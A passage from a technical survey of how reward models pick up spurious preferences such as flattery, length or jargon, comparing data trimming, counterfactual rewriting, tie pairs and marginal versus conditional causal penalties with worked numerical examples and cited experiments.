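In the first column, the combination beats either part alone by about three standard errors. The model with neither part is a poor baseline, though. It should do well when the shortcut still works, but it scored far below the weighted model there, and its results varied widely between runs.

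Weighting cannot fill an empty cell in the data, and weights calculated from a table that pools different kinds of request can hide one. The 200 responses with a weight of 10 all answer requests for advice, so the weighted data still contain no flattering maths responses that are bad.

### Leaving out prompts with an empty cell

A developer can drop the maths prompts and claim only that the penalty corrects for flattery on advice. This practice, known as trimming, is common in medical research, where analysts exclude patients who would almost always receive the same treatment. In the example, dropping 4,000 maths responses and recomputing the weights reduces the effective number of flattering responses only from 760 to about 740, because the maths prompts had no bad flattering responses.

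A reward model trained without the maths prompts can still be used to score maths responses, and those scores may well depend on flattery. The narrower claim is therefore useful only if something else, such as an answer checker, scores the maths responses.

Dropping maths from the penalty but keeping it in the preference loss would be worse, since the loss would still favour flattering proofs. A compromise is to remove only the pairs that contain a flattering maths response. The remaining maths pairs still teach the model about proofs and no longer link compliments to correctness. The model's score for a flattering proof then depends on what it learned from advice, so the claim still can't cover such proofs.

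Where the gaps don't follow prompt types, a developer can use the masked-text classifier from the previous section and drop responses whose predicted probability of flattery is below 0.1 or above 0.9. How well this works depends on the classifier's accuracy. With the previous section's unmasked estimates for Amazon reviews, the rule would discard at least 94% of the data. But trimming is the only defensible option for combinations that nobody could write.

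### Collecting pairs with an assigned tone

More data from the same source would make the estimates less noisy but leave the correlation in place. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) analyses this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model comes to rely on a spurious feature when preferred responses have more of it on average than rejected ones, or when differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the source, so the reliance persists even with unlimited data from that source.

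Collecting new pairs helps if the developer controls which responses flatter. Suppose writers write a good and a bad response to each of 1,000 prompts, and a coin toss decides whether each response flatters. About 250 pairs will have a plain winner and a flattering loser, five times as many as in the original 5,000 pairs. A smaller, targeted addition also helps. Adding 600 bad flattering responses to the example raises the effective number of flattering responses from 760 to about 2,450, while adding 600 responses from the original source would raise it to only about 810.

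Assigning tone by coin toss also breaks any link between tone and unrecorded influences on quality, provided that writers follow the assignment and the tone does not change the content. A writer who has to flatter may soften a correction so much that it no longer corrects the error. Raters who enjoy compliments may also prefer the flattering response even if it is wrong. It is safer to decide in advance which response is correct, or to have raters check the claims against a reference answer.

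Before paying writers, a developer can search larger datasets for natural examples. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, searched 140,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. They looked for pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. They kept 1,000 of these pairs as a test set. Five public reward models agreed with people on only 33% of them on average. Training only on such pairs would be a mistake because the longer response always loses, but they are useful when added to data with the opposite pattern.

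The penalty is useful even when the data are fully balanced. Makar and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background was unrelated to the type of bird. The classifiers with a marginal penalty did better than those without one, which fits the argument that the penalty reduces noise.

### Making the missing responses from existing ones

The easiest way to add examples is to reuse existing responses. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with responses borrowed from other prompts. It labels a prompt's own response as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as tied. A flattering response to another prompt is a bad response to this one, so the method adds examples that are both flattering and bad. It raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses,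 from 80.6% to 84.2%. But the borrowed responses are bad because they are off topic, so a reward model can learn to reject them and still reward flattery in a response that addresses the question but gets it wrong.

Rewriting can produce that kind of response. Bharadwaj and colleagues first made a contingency table for each of their five attributes, sorting the 2,500 pairs mentioned earlier, from the public Skywork collection, by whether the chosen response had the attribute and whether the rejected one did. When only one response was structured as a list, it was chosen in 65.5% of pairs and rejected in the rest, so both combinations were present but unevenly represented.

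They then selected pairs in which neither response had the attribute and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to add it, keeping the original chosen response as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs for each attribute and fine-tuned existing reward models on them.

They tested the result with the exaggerated rewrites described earlier and measured miscalibration, the share of comparisons in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of three human raters. On average it fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The average conceals large differences between attributes:

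| | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points across the other three attributes.

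Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models had not favoured sycophancy or lists more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. The design makes overcorrection likely because the attribute appears only in the rejected response of each counterfactual pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues list no other fine-tuning data for length, vagueness and sycophancy. A reward model can lower its loss on such data by giving a lower score to any response with the attribute.

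The running example shows how the number of added pairs matters. If a developer adds $n$ pairs with a plain winner and a flattering loser, the best bonus for a model with access only to tone becomes

$$\ln\frac{3648}{48+n}.$$

The bias toward flattery reaches zero at 3,600 added pairs. With 5,000, it is −0.3, so the model is now biased against flattery. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also describes adding the attribute only to rejected responses, then keeping a pair only if the chosen response is still substantively better. This filter protects against wrong labels but not overcorrection.

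Ties avoid the problem. Moya and colleagues change the style of a preferred response, keep its content, and let each version win half the time. If $m$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Training therefore pushes towards counterfactual invariance itself, at least for the texts in the ties, whereas a causal penalty enforces only a statistical consequence of it.

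The push from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between the model's two scores, so a tie with a gap of 4 points pushes almost ten times as hard as one with a gap of 0.2. Some ties can increase reliance on spurious features, because training adjusts the model's other weights at the same time. Moya and colleagues recommend selecting the ties with the largest gaps, which requires only the current model's scores. Ties selected this way reduced reliance on spurious features by a similar amount to randomly chosen ties, but fewer were needed.

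In the formula $r = aQ + bZ + cQZ$ from the previous section, ties made only from preferred responses push $b + c$, the effect of flattery on good responses, towards zero. They contain no information about $b$, the effect on bad responses, so a developer has to rewrite rejected responses as well to cover those that are both bad and flattering.

### Letting a language model name what matters

All of these rewriting methods need a list of spurious attributes. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), is meant to work without one. A language model names five attributes that ought to determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then creates pairs called causal augmentations by improving a rejected response or degrading a chosen one on a single attribute, and the better version is labeled as preferred. Crome also creates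 neutral augmentations by attaching two responses to an unrelated question and labeling them a tie.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with ordinary training and with *RRM*. The table shows the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B. reWordBench contains RewardBench items edited in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding spaces.

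| | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| *RRM* | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

A test on familiar data would again have missed the improvement. *RRM* used a training set of similar size, so the extra data alone do not explain Crome's lead. But Crome scored lower than *RRM* on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, 65.8% to 69.2%.

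Crome depends heavily on the language model that names the attributes and writes the new responses. Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash and then repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model. With Gemma, for reward models that compare two responses directly, Crome's lead over *RRM* shrank by more than half, from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They fairly take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works. The named attributes may also be the wrong ones. If the language model lists "depth" and improves it by adding paragraphs, the causal augmentations will teach the reward model to favour length.

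Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute often changes spurious ones too, and they rely on the neutral augmentations, which are pairs labeled as ties, to correct for this. But these pairs contain only irrelevant responses. Srivastava and colleagues say that training on these pairs teaches a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. Any response that addresses the question therefore still gets a bonus for bullet points.

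One of their variants fits the purpose better. It rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one but keeps its style, then labels the rewrite and the chosen response a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, although the standard version did best on RewardBench.

### Whether rewritten responses fill the cell

A rewritten response belongs in the empty cell only if it has the intended tone and quality and otherwise resembles a natural response. Automatic checks cover only part of this. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a rewrite that shares too few words with the original and, for some types of prompt, one that changes a number, but a rewrite that drops a "not" could pass both checks. If no rewrite of a response passes, the pair keeps its full original weight in training. The responses that are hardest to rewrite are therefore not corrected, and claims about the trained model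 should exclude them.

Filters can also be too lenient. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o-mini change the length of responses without changing their content, and change the content at a fixed length. A classifier then checked the results and rejected at most about 1% of them. Either GPT-4o-mini is very reliable at this task or the classifier missed many failures.

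Their reward model stopped favouring length, but it is less clear that it learned to judge content. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs where people preferred a much shorter response, and from 48.6% to 50.6% on RewardBench, but guessing gives 50%. The language model they trained with it provides better evidence that it did. Its length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% using the original reward model, and its responses were 45% shorter. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, since another debiasing method produced equally short responses and a win rate of 12.2%.

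The rewriting model may also leave a recognisable style. In the pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote every losing response and no winning one. The data therefore contain no winning responses rewritten by GPT-4o, and a reward model can lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's habits instead of jargon. Liu, Miao and colleagues also find that rewrites introduce systematic changes unrelated to the intended attribute. Their method edits the last layer of a trained reward model and sets aside one component for changes that all rewrites share. They tested it on RM-Bench-Hard, where the better response always has the plainer style. Removing the component reduced the average gain from 8.3 to 6.7 points, although one of the five reward models did better without it.

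Bharadwaj and colleagues' improvement probably does not come entirely from the rewriter's style. GPT-4o had rewritten both responses in each of their test pairs (to correct for rewriting errors, as a later section explains), so a reward model that had only learned to penalize GPT-4o's style would have improved little on them. But the same instructions were used to add jargon and vagueness to the training and test data, so the improvement may not extend to the jargon that people and other models write.

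Results on natural text are more mixed. Liu, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models on rewritten pairs combined with ordinary ones. Accuracy on their 1,000 Arena pairs, which contain no rewrites, rose by an average of 4.2 points, but one model gained 15.0 points and the other four averaged 1.5. Fine-tuning in the manner of *RRM* raised accuracy on the same pairs by 4.8 points. On RM-Bench-Hard, the *RRM* approach raised accuracy by 4.2 points, and fine-tuning with the rewritten pairs raised it by 2.0. The Arena gains may partly reflect overcorrection, because a model that had simply learned to penalize length would also improve on those pairs.

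A developer can test for a rewriting style by masking the compliments and training a classifier to distinguish rewritten responses from original ones. If the classifier succeeds, the developer should either balance the pairs so that rewritten responses win as often as they lose, or pass both responses in each pair through the same rewriting model. It also helps to hold out some natural responses in the thin cell for testing. In the example, holding out 100 of the 200 bad flattering responses would allow a rough comparison. If the trained model gives low scores to rewritten flattery but not to the held-out responses, the rewrites have not made up for the shortage of natural ones.

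## Which hidden common causes matter, and which penalty fits

A causal penalty requires the content of a response, meaning the part that the attribute does not influence, to be unrelated to the attribute. The marginal penalty requires this across the whole dataset, and the conditional penalty requires it within each preference label. These conditions are less strict than "no hidden common causes", because some hidden common causes violate neither of them. Others violate one or both, so a developer has to know how flattery and preference came to be correlated before choosing a penalty.

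### Where the correlation comes from

A hidden factor can influence a response's tone and the annotators' choice without changing the response's content. Suppose a developer runs one language model under two instructions, one of which asks for compliments, and always displays the flattering response on the left. If annotators tend to pick whatever is on the left, flattering responses will be chosen more often. The instruction is then a common cause of tone and choice, even though the flattering responses are no better or worse than the plain ones.

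Other hidden factors influence both tone and content, and the topic of the prompt is an obvious candidate. A language model may write warmly about cooking and dryly about tax, and may also give more accurate answers about cooking. Flattering responses will then have better content on average, even though the flattery doesn't improve the content.

The correlation can also come from selection, meaning how pairs get into the dataset. Veitch and colleagues give the example of training data that include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the data even if they are unrelated among films in general. A quality check that discards surprising preference pairs could similarly create a correlation between tone and label.

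If tone itself has no effect on the choice, a hidden factor that influences only the label does not interfere with either condition, but it can still cause other problems. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls unrecorded information that affects feedback "hidden context", and proves that ordinary preference training averages over it according to a voting rule called the Borda count.

### Which independence holds in which case

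Veitch and colleagues' theorem separates data in which the text influences the label from data in which the label influences the text. Preference data are normally of the former type, since an annotator reads two finished responses and then chooses. The label comes first if, for example, a developer asks a writer for a deliberately bad response. Applied to reward models, the theorem has three parts:

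| How the data arose | An invariant score is independent of the attribute | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Text influences label, no selection, hidden common cause of attribute and label allowed | Over all responses | Marginal |
| Text influences label, selection allowed, no hidden common cause, attribute does not affect the choice | Within each label | Conditional |
| Label influences text | Within each label | Conditional |

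So the theorem allows some confounding. In the example with the left-hand responses, content and tone are unrelated, and the annotators' habit does not change that. An invariant score depends only on content, so it is also unrelated to tone and incurs no marginal penalty.

This would no longer hold if we compared only responses with the same label. Among the preferred responses, a flattering one may have won because of its position, whereas a plain one won despite being on the right and so probably had better content. Statisticians call the label a collider here because it has two causes. Those causes become correlated among cases with the same label.

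With selection, by contrast, the conditional penalty fits and the marginal one does not. Suppose there are 4,000 pairs, each with one good and one bad response. Half of the good responses and half of the bad ones are flattering, and annotators pick the good response 90% of the time, regardless of tone. In 1,000 of these pairs, a plain response beats a flattering one. A reviewer assumes these results are mistakes and discards 800 of the pairs. Most of the remaining winners are now flattering. Among all remaining responses, 60% of the flattering ones are good, compared with 40% of the plain ones, so an unbiased reward model would incur a marginal penalty. But the conditional penalty is zero, because 90% of winners and 10% of losers are good whether they are flattering or plain.

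This only works if the compliments did not sway the annotators. Veitch and colleagues call such an association purely spurious, and they write the condition as

$$L \perp T \mid T^{\perp}, Z.$$

Given the attribute and the content it does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. If annotators like flattery and a filter also selects on tone and label, the theorem supports neither penalty.

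### A sound reward model that the marginal penalty damages

In the running example, an ideal reward model scores good responses 1 and bad ones 0. The marginal penalty pushes this model to deduct points for flattery. The conditional penalty does not change it, but only because the annotators always choose the good response, so the label matches quality.

The annotators now choose the bad response in 10% of pairs, regardless of tone. The table shows the share of good responses, which equals the ideal model's average score.

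| | Flattering | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Preferred | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Rejected | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The gap among rejected responses is 0.65, nearly as large as the 0.75 in the marginal comparison. Good flattering responses outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a few annotation errors put more good than bad responses among the rejected flattering ones. The conditional penalty would be right if the label had determined the tone, but here the tone is correlated with quality itself, which the label records only noisily.

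### A sound reward model that the conditional penalty damages

Now suppose quality is unrelated to tone, and annotators like flattery. The 6,000 responses form 3,000 pairs, again with one good and one bad response in each, and a third of the responses are flattering.

| | Responses | Chance of winning | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, flattering | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| Good, plain | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1,400 | 600 |
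| Bad, flattering | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Bad, plain | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 1,800 |

Half of the flattering responses and half of the plain ones are good, so the ideal model's average score is 0.5 for both tones and it incurs no marginal penalty. But among preferred responses, 900 of the 1,400 flattering ones (0.64) are good, compared with 1,400 of the 1,600 plain ones (0.875). Among rejected responses, the good shares are 0.17 for flattering ones and 0.25 for plain ones. The flattering winners are worse as a group than the plain winners because many bad responses won because they flattered.

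The conditional penalty is therefore positive, and it would push the reward model towards the kind of flattery bonus that the penalty is meant to remove. To even out the averages, the model would have to add 0.23 points to flattering responses among the winners and 0.08 among the losers.

This case may well be the common one in natural preference data, where an attribute is often a concern because annotators like it. Wang and colleagues include it in their causal diagram as a direct arrow from the attribute to the label. They derive the marginal penalty from that diagram, but justify the conditional version on practical grounds.

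### When the topic shapes both tone and content

Neither penalty fits if a hidden factor influences both tone and content. Take equal numbers of responses about cooking and tax. On cooking, 80% of responses flatter and 80% are good. On tax, 20% flatter and 40% are good. Within each topic, tone and quality are unrelated. Pairs form at random within a topic, and annotators choose the better response or toss a coin if the two are equally good. The ideal model's average scores are then:

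| | Flattering | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Preferred | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Rejected | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Cooking only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tax only | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Flattering responses are more often about cooking, where the answers are better, and splitting by label does not remove this association. Veitch and colleagues name this problem as the main limitation of their method. They describe the result as overly conservative because training discards more information than necessary.

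The last two rows suggest the remedy, which is to compare flattering and plain responses within each topic. With $E$ for topic, the marginal penalty becomes

$$\sum_{e} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid Z{=}0, E{=}e),\; P(r \mid Z{=}1, E{=}e)\big).$$

Fawkes and Evans justify this by proving that an invariant score is independent of the attribute given any valid adjustment set, meaning a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between the attribute and the score. The set must exclude variables through which the attribute affects the score, and any consequences of those variables. In the example, topic qualifies because it comes before the response and explains the whole correlation between tone and content. The label does not qualify in the example where annotators like flattery, because tone and content both influence it. All of Veitch and colleagues' conditions follow from this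 rule.

Comparing within topics also closes part of a loophole described earlier, in which a reward model lowers the penalty by shifting its scores for whole groups of prompts. Shifting the scores for all tax prompts by the same amount no longer affects the penalty, but shifting them by different amounts for different tax prompts still does.

This adds more cells to fill, and small topics make the estimates noisy. The topics also have to be narrow enough. If "tax" covers both simple deductions and international trusts, difficulty may still influence tone and quality within it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) instead proposes a method that tries to recover the underlying features of a text that are free of the bias, then trains the reward model on those. The method does not assume that the underlying features are independent of one another, but it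 does require the distribution of the spurious features to vary strongly enough with a recorded proxy for them.

### Experiments with a mismatched penalty

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews, with the language model BERT as the classifier. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to plant a signal correlated with the review score. The conditional penalty fit the causal structure here because people write a review to explain a score they have already chosen. When they reversed the planted signal in each review, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could make predictions stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

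In a more natural test, they predicted whether a product was tagged as clothing, with the sentiment of the review as the attribute. The product again comes before the text. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives, the predictions of models with the marginal penalty changed more than those of models without any penalty. They also predicted how many readers found a review helpful. Here the text comes first, since readers vote after reading, and the marginal penalty worked. In both tasks, the matching penalty gave the most stable accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and label changed.

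Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the theory to several attributes and several data sources. They prove that no single independence condition is right for every way an attribute and a label can become correlated, even with one attribute. If the sources differ in content, only comparisons within a source remain valid. This is the argument for comparing within topics.

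Their experiment with photographs of toys combines two of the problems. The classifier had to recognise five categories of toy. Lighting depended on category in the training data but not in the test data, and the photographs came from sources that contained different toys. The right comparison is therefore within both category and source.

| Scores compared across lighting conditions | Test accuracy |
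|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| Over all photographs | 72.7% |
| Within each source | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and source | 85.4% |

At their best settings, even the mismatched penalties did better than no penalty, but they were sensitive to the penalty's weight. Accuracy fell below 40% as the weight of the penalty that compared only within sources rose, while the penalty that compared within both category and source gave steady results. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the sources did not differ in content, and comparing within sources as well as categories raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

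Kaur and colleagues tuned their models on validation data that resembled the test data. A developer who doesn't yet know how the correlation will change can't do that, so a mismatched penalty with a badly chosen weight could do more harm than the table suggests.

### The planted agreement phrase

Wang and colleagues' test of sycophancy is the most striking evidence for the conditional penalty on reward models. In each prompt, a user asks a question, proposes the correct answer and admits to being unsure. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and of the rejected response with 20%. The dataset had only 1,727 examples, so they mixed it with a public dialogue dataset when they first fine-tuned Llama-3 8B. They then trained reward models on the pairs, used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and sampled 50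 responses to every test prompt.

| Reward model | Reported rate of the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

These percentages are averages over three reinforcement learning runs, but it is unclear what they count. Wang and colleagues first write that they checked whether the phrase appeared in any of the 50 responses, and then that the table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 contained it. If a model uses the phrase with the same probability in every response, a rate of 19.78% implies a probability of 0.4% under the first definition and 96.8% under the second.

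| Reward model | Implied use per response, if all 50 must have the phrase | Implied use per response, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 5.1% |
| Marginal penalty | 99.1% | 2.0% |
| Conditional penalty | 96.8% | 0.4% |

Real models will use the phrase more on some prompts than on others, so these figures only illustrate the range. The three models rank in the same order under either definition, but the size of the improvement is unknown. Under the stricter definition, the conditional model could still begin most of its responses with the phrase.

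The user's answer is correct in this prompt format, so "Yes, you are right." is true. The experiment therefore measures whether a penalty can remove a stock phrase, not whether it reduces sycophancy in the usual sense, where a model endorses a user's mistakes.

The conditional penalty is the right one when the phrase is planted according to the label. Whether a response has the phrase then depends only on its label and chance, so content and phrase are unrelated among chosen responses and among rejected ones. They are related over all responses, because 80% of those with the phrase were chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. A model that scores every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0 would therefore average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it, and incur a marginal penalty. The label affects the attribute in this experiment, which is the reverse of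 the direction in Wang and colleagues' own diagram.

But this doesn't fully explain the result. A marginal penalty that evened out those averages would make the reward model deduct 0.6 points for the phrase, and the language model should then avoid it. Instead, the language model trained with the marginal penalty used the phrase at about three times the rate of the one trained with the conditional penalty. The marginal penalty seems to have corrected too little.

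The weight of the penalty is one possible reason. Wang and colleagues chose it from eight values between 0 and 10. On these data, a strong marginal penalty conflicts with the preference loss, but a strong conditional penalty need not. A reward model can also reduce the marginal penalty by moving all its scores closer together, which leaves the phrase with a small bonus that reinforcement learning can still exploit. It also matters that the first round of fine-tuning had already taught the language model to use the phrase. Comparing scores for matched responses with and without the phrase would show whether the reward models differed as much as the language models did.

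The experiment is weak evidence that the conditional penalty is better for natural preference data. If people choose flattering responses because they enjoy them, the example with 6,000 responses resembles such data more closely than the experiment does, and in that example the conditional penalty adds a bias.

The causal structure does not always favour one penalty. In Wang and colleagues' sentiment experiments, where the two responses to a prompt share the attribute, a model that scores only correctness satisfies both independence conditions. The large differences between the penalties in those experiments probably have practical causes, such as the noisy estimates and the weights discussed earlier.

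### Finding out which case applies

A table of tone against label is not enough to determine which penalty fits. In the example where annotators like flattery, they prefer 70% of flattering responses and 40% of plain ones. A developer could produce the same percentages by adding compliments according to the label, and would then need the other penalty.

Kaur and colleagues show that comparing several data sources can sometimes reveal why attributes are correlated with the label. This requires that all the attributes are recorded, that all those correlated with the label became so in the same way, and that the sources do not differ in content. If the label is unrelated to the source once the attributes are known, the correlation comes from selection. If that test fails but the text is unrelated to the source once the attributes and label are known, the label determined the attributes. If both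 tests fail, there is a common cause. When the sources do differ in content, the data cannot distinguish these cases, and researchers have to rely on knowledge of how the data arose.

Choices alone are a poor guide to bias in other settings too. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove for a simple model of repeated choice that an observer who sees only a user's actions cannot distinguish a user with certain fixed biases from an unbiased user in different circumstances. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare language models, says that stylistic bias is hard to separate from users' real preferences when prompts are open-ended.

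A sample with independent quality judgements helps more than further preference labels. The developer can use it to compare the share of good responses between tones over the whole sample, within each label and within each topic. A penalty is suspect if it relies on a comparison where the shares differ, because it would penalise even an unbiased reward model. With 100 flattering and 100 plain responses from the preferred group, the gap between 0.64 and 0.875 would be about four standard errors. Equal shares are less conclusive, since good responses can still differ in other ways, such as depth or difficulty.

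The right penalty also depends on how the data were made. If writers assigned tone at random, as the previous section recommended, content and tone are unrelated by design, and the marginal penalty fits even if annotators prefer compliments. Pairs that someone wrote to match a label need the conditional penalty. If a dataset contains both kinds, applying each penalty to the pairs it fits is safer than choosing one for the whole dataset.

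### When users write the prompts and judge the answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study a person's objective as a common cause of what they ask and how they judge the answers. This common cause is hard to avoid in data from real users. For example, someone who wants help asks for it and rewards useful answers, while someone testing safety writes prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour and rewards harmless answers.

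Kobalczyk and van der Schaar based their case study on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with a helpful part and a harmless part. Raters judged each part only by its own objective. *Distributional Preference Learning* had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so every pair had one judgement of helpfulness and one of harmlessness. They used these labels to build six training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the objective matched the prompt type in 50% to 100% of cases. At 50% the objective gives no information about the prompt type, and at 100% it determines the type, as in the original data.

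The three architectures compared all received the objective as an input. The basic model attached it to a numerical representation of the text. The multihead model processed the text without the objective, then used a separate scoring layer for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the objective from the processed text, and training the model to make this prediction fail discouraged it from using the type of prompt as a shortcut.

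The table shows accuracy on inconsistent cases, where the objective does not match the type of prompt, such as judging the helpfulness of an answer to a harmful request.

| Matching cases in training | Basic | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did best as long as the training data contained some inconsistent cases. When 80% of cases matched, it beat the basic model by 4.6 points. Without any inconsistent cases, all three models scored just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and their ranking reversed. The data then contained no ordinary requests from safety-minded users, so no architecture could learn how those users judge such requests.

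Accuracy on consistent cases would not have revealed the problem, because at 100% matching the adversarial model reached 68.4% on these cases, tied for its highest figure. The common cause does not explain all of the 14.9-point gap between consistent and inconsistent cases. The gap was already 2.6 points at 50% matching, possibly because the synthetic labels are harder to predict.

The same structure would cause problems for a penalty on a surface attribute, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test. For example, apologetic language is probably more common in answers to harmful requests. A penalty that pooled both types of prompt would compare refusals with ordinary answers, such as recipes. Comparing within each objective would require good and bad examples of both apologetic and unapologetic answers for each group of users.

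Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the link between a rater's objective and the texts they see. The objective still affects the judgements, so raters will disagree. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomised collection as the gold standard. They also point out that real users' objectives are not directly observable, so all three architectures had information that most preference datasets lack.

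## When the common cause was never recorded

Comparing flattering and plain responses within each topic only works if someone recorded the topic. Many common causes, such as a user's expertise or mood, appear nowhere in a preference dataset. Collecting new data can sometimes break the link these causes create between flattery and preference. With existing data, a developer can still work out how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Several recent training methods try to separate genuine from spurious features without knowing the cause.

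### What data collection can remove

Randomly assigning prompts to annotators, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend, also keeps annotators' expertise and taste from being correlated with the texts they read. Shuffling which response appears on the left does the same for screen position. But neither step changes the texts themselves, so in the previous section's example about cooking and tax, tone and quality would stay correlated no matter who judged the answers. Removing that correlation requires assigning the tone at random, as described earlier.

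Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also propose recording information about users and asking them to explain their choices. If the objective is recorded, a developer can compare tones among people who share it, which removes confounding by the objective but not by other causes. Written reasons can reveal causes that nobody thought to record. For example, an annotator who rejects an answer because it omits a drug interaction is probably judging as a clinician.

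However, annotators give their reasons after reading, so the tone may have influenced those reasons. Comparing only choices with the same stated reason could therefore create the collider problem that arises with preference labels. It's safer to use the reasons to decide what to ask annotators before they read anything. Annotators may also not realise that a compliment swayed them.

Another option is to have different groups judge the same pairs. Suppose doctors choose the response with more jargon in 70% of a large set of pairs, and patients choose it in 40%. Both groups read identical texts, so the difference must come from the readers. However, this comparison can't reveal a taste that the groups share. If doctors and patients enjoy compliments equally, for example, their choices will not differ on flattery.

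### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Existing data cannot show whether a hidden cause is present. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone cannot even refute the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias. Sensitivity analysis therefore calculates how large the bias would be for a hidden cause of a given strength.

The simplest case is a linear score. Let $Z$ be 1 for flattering responses and 0 for plain ones, let $U$ be the hidden cause, and suppose

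$$r = \alpha + \beta Z + \gamma U + \varepsilon,$$

where the average of $\varepsilon$ is zero whatever the values of $Z$ and $U$. Taking the average score for each tone and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid Z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid Z{=}0] = \beta + \gamma\delta, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid Z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid Z{=}0].$$

The effect of flattery is $\beta$, but a developer who doesn't know about $U$ would attribute the whole difference in score to flattery and be wrong by $\gamma\delta$. The hidden cause therefore produces an error only if it affects the score and is distributed differently between the two tones.

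In the cooking and tax example, an unbiased reward model gave flattering responses an average of 0.72 and plain ones 0.48. Let $U$ be 1 for cooking and 0 for tax, and suppose nobody recorded it. Cooking responses score 0.4 points higher on average, so $\gamma = 0.4$. Cooking accounts for 80% of the flattering responses and 20% of the plain ones, so $\delta = 0.6$. The product is 0.24, which is the entire gap. If a penalty forced the gap to zero and the effect of topic stayed the same, $\beta$ would become −0.24, and the model would wrongly deduct points for flattery.

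Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) expressed the same bias in terms of shares of variation, which are easier to judge than $\gamma$ and $\delta$. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) restates it,

$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\,R^2_Z}{1-R^2_Z}} \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(r^{\perp Z})}{\mathrm{sd}(Z)}.$$

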